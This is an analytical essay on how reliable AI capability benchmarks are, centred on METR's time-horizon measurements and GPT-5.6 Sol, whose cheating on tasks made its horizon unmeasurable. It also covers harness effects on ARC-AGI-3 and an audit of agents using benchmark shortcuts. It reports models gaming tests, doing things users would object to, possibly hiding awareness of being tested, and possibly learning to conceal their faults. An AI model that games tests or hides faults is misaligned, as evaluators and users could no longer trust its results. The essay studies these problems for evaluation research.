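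The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. In its January announcement of the current test, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) said that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Adding tasks to the previous version lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But in its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the enlarged test "nearly saturated", and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

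Having few tasks at the critical length also makes a score easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks that take one to four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 were. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could improve its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. The essay does not show that any developer did so.

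### The March revision

METR had already examined how far its results depended on its statistical choices. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty made all the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) then tried other reasonable changes. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, went from about 12 hours to these values:

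| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Mark every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for every model | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only the private tasks | 7.2 hours |

In the top row, better performance on short tasks oddly lowers the horizon. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a steep curve would give such failures almost no probability. The fitted curve is therefore shallow and falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter length. Using the same slope for every model avoids some of this problem, and it also gave the best predictions for tasks that METR had left out of the fitting.

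The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore probably shorter than they look, just as a leaderboard's winner is probably worse than its score. METR could not rule out that adjusting for this would reduce leading models' horizons by anywhere from 0% to 60%.

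The drop on private tasks could mean that answers to the public ones had leaked, since Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on several of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at tasks of that type. If so, a handful of tasks changed the horizon by 40% without any leak.

All these alternatives gave results inside METR's published interval, and none changed the result by a factor of two or more. The March post's table of important uncertainties did not include the treatment of cheating, which changed a result by a factor of 24 three months later. Checking many reasonable choices is useful, but it only shows how sensitive a result is to the choices that somebody thinks to vary.

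Another LessWrong essay, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, argues that the intervals are too wide to separate models that obviously differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As on Terminal-Bench, separate intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about the difference between models that attempt the same tasks, and METR notes that the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated. This defence is weaker if one model cheats far more than another, because the rule for scoring cheating then affects their horizons unequally and its effect doesn't cancel out in the comparison.

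### What METR concluded

METR published all three values for GPT-5.6 Sol and said that none of them was a robust measurement. It judged the risk from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. METR did not expect the model to make fully automated AI research possible, and did not think it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

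This is reasonable, because a model whose true horizon had jumped to 270 hours would probably have stood out on other tests. But this evidence is weaker than a successful measurement, because the developer supplied the other scores and nobody can tell from a long-term trend whether a new model has departed from it.

OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

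METR still avoided a misleading result by publishing all three values. Under its usual rule, it could have reported only 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked like an ordinary new model. Readers would not have known that the figure depended on how METR scored the cheating.

The press reported the main point, that the measurement had failed. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. The Decoder also reported that METR considered none of the values reliable. Neither article gave the 71-hour estimate or any of the intervals.

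Both articles nevertheless ranked the model. A subheading in The Decoder said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "still leads", because METR had put that model's horizon at 16 hours or more. Transformer likewise called 11.3 hours less impressive than Mythos's result. Mythos ranks higher only if cheating counts as failure, and even then the interval of 5 to 40 hours is too wide to establish that order. Two articles are little evidence about readers in general. They suggest that readers take in a plain warning that a number is unreliable more easily than an interval, but still use the number if it is given.

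### What decision-makers could infer

If METR caught nearly all the cheating, the lower end of the standard interval suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks of about five hours without cheating at least half the time. A company deciding whether to try the model on half-day programming jobs could use that estimate. But the test gave no useful upper limit, which an official would need to judge whether a model is too capable to release.

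The cheating was also informative in itself, because a buyer could infer from it that the model's work needs checking, especially on long tasks. OpenAI's own tests also suggested this. According to Transformer, the company found that in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from its employees' work, the model did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

There was less agreement about what the cheating implied for more serious misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the cheating, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. But Transformer pointed to a finding by Apollo Research, another AI safety testing group, that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned much less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. The model may have been less aware of the tests, or it may have been aware without saying so. METR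 itself warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide its faults.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

A score can also change sharply without any dispute about cheating. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with a specialised one called the Provider Adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers cannot use the Provider Adapter.

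The gap is much larger than most differences from running a test on another system, such as those on Terminal-Bench. Both scores can be correct, since a harness affects a model's behavior as well as its score. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% shows what Astra can do with software that suits it. A reader who sees only the higher score would probably attribute some of the harness's effect to the model.

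METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same set of attempts and differed only in how those attempts were scored. They could also differ much more than percentage scores, which stop at 100, because a time horizon has no upper limit.

### Protocol validity in agent benchmarks

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability*, looked for misleading scores across many tests. They say a benchmark has protocol validity if an agent cannot succeed without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The protocol includes the questions, the scoring, and everything the agent can see, use or change.

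Their audit treats a score as misleading only if the benchmark made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that comes across a hidden answer but doesn't use it passes. Agents can fail the audit without breaking any rule, for example by finding a published solution to a problem they were meant to work out. Faulty tests, like those in SWE-bench Verified, can make a score misleading even if the agent did nothing unusual.

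Shao and colleagues used a language model to examine the records of 2,385 attempts on 15 benchmarks, then checked its findings against those records. They found evidence that a shortcut was available and used in 67.0% of attempts on Frontier Science and 66.7% of tasks on AutoLab. Where they could compare scores on the same task with and without the shortcut, the score with it was 0.45 to 1.00 higher, on a scale where 1 is full marks.

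These figures show that when an agent uses a shortcut, the shortcut can account for most or all of its score. They don't mean that the average benchmark score is inflated by half or more, because the two percentages come from individual benchmarks and the comparisons cover only cases in which there was a shortcut to compare.

METR knew how GPT-5.6 Sol did with the shortcuts but not how it would have done on the same tasks without them, so its three rules amount to guesses about the second result. METR could have closed the loopholes and run those tasks again, although the model might have found others. Rewording the instructions might also have helped, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

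### METR's later measurements

METR has since used a wider range of evidence. When it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) asked directly whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It tested the model on five tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly and assessing a set of arguments.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also studied AI research inside Anthropic from August to October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It stated this uncertainty clearly, but readers could not check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

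On 20 November METR published an update to its capability measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks address the shortage of long tasks that made the June result unstable, although METR still has to estimate how long they would take people.

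Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models are better, however. METR rated Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

Results from real work also suggest caution about long horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated in November that AI agents succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on these tasks in October was therefore only two or three hours, well below the lowest of METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's tasks are different, and METR has long said they are cleaner than most real work.

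Ramez Naam argues from such data that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about both current abilities and their growth (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). His argument about current abilities is well supported, at least for readers who take a horizon on METR's tasks as a forecast for their own office. The case about growth is less clear. In March, OpenAI's agents had succeeded at only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. Fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled roughly every five months. Naam claims that growth was much slower at 80% reliability, but two success rates per month are too few to check that.
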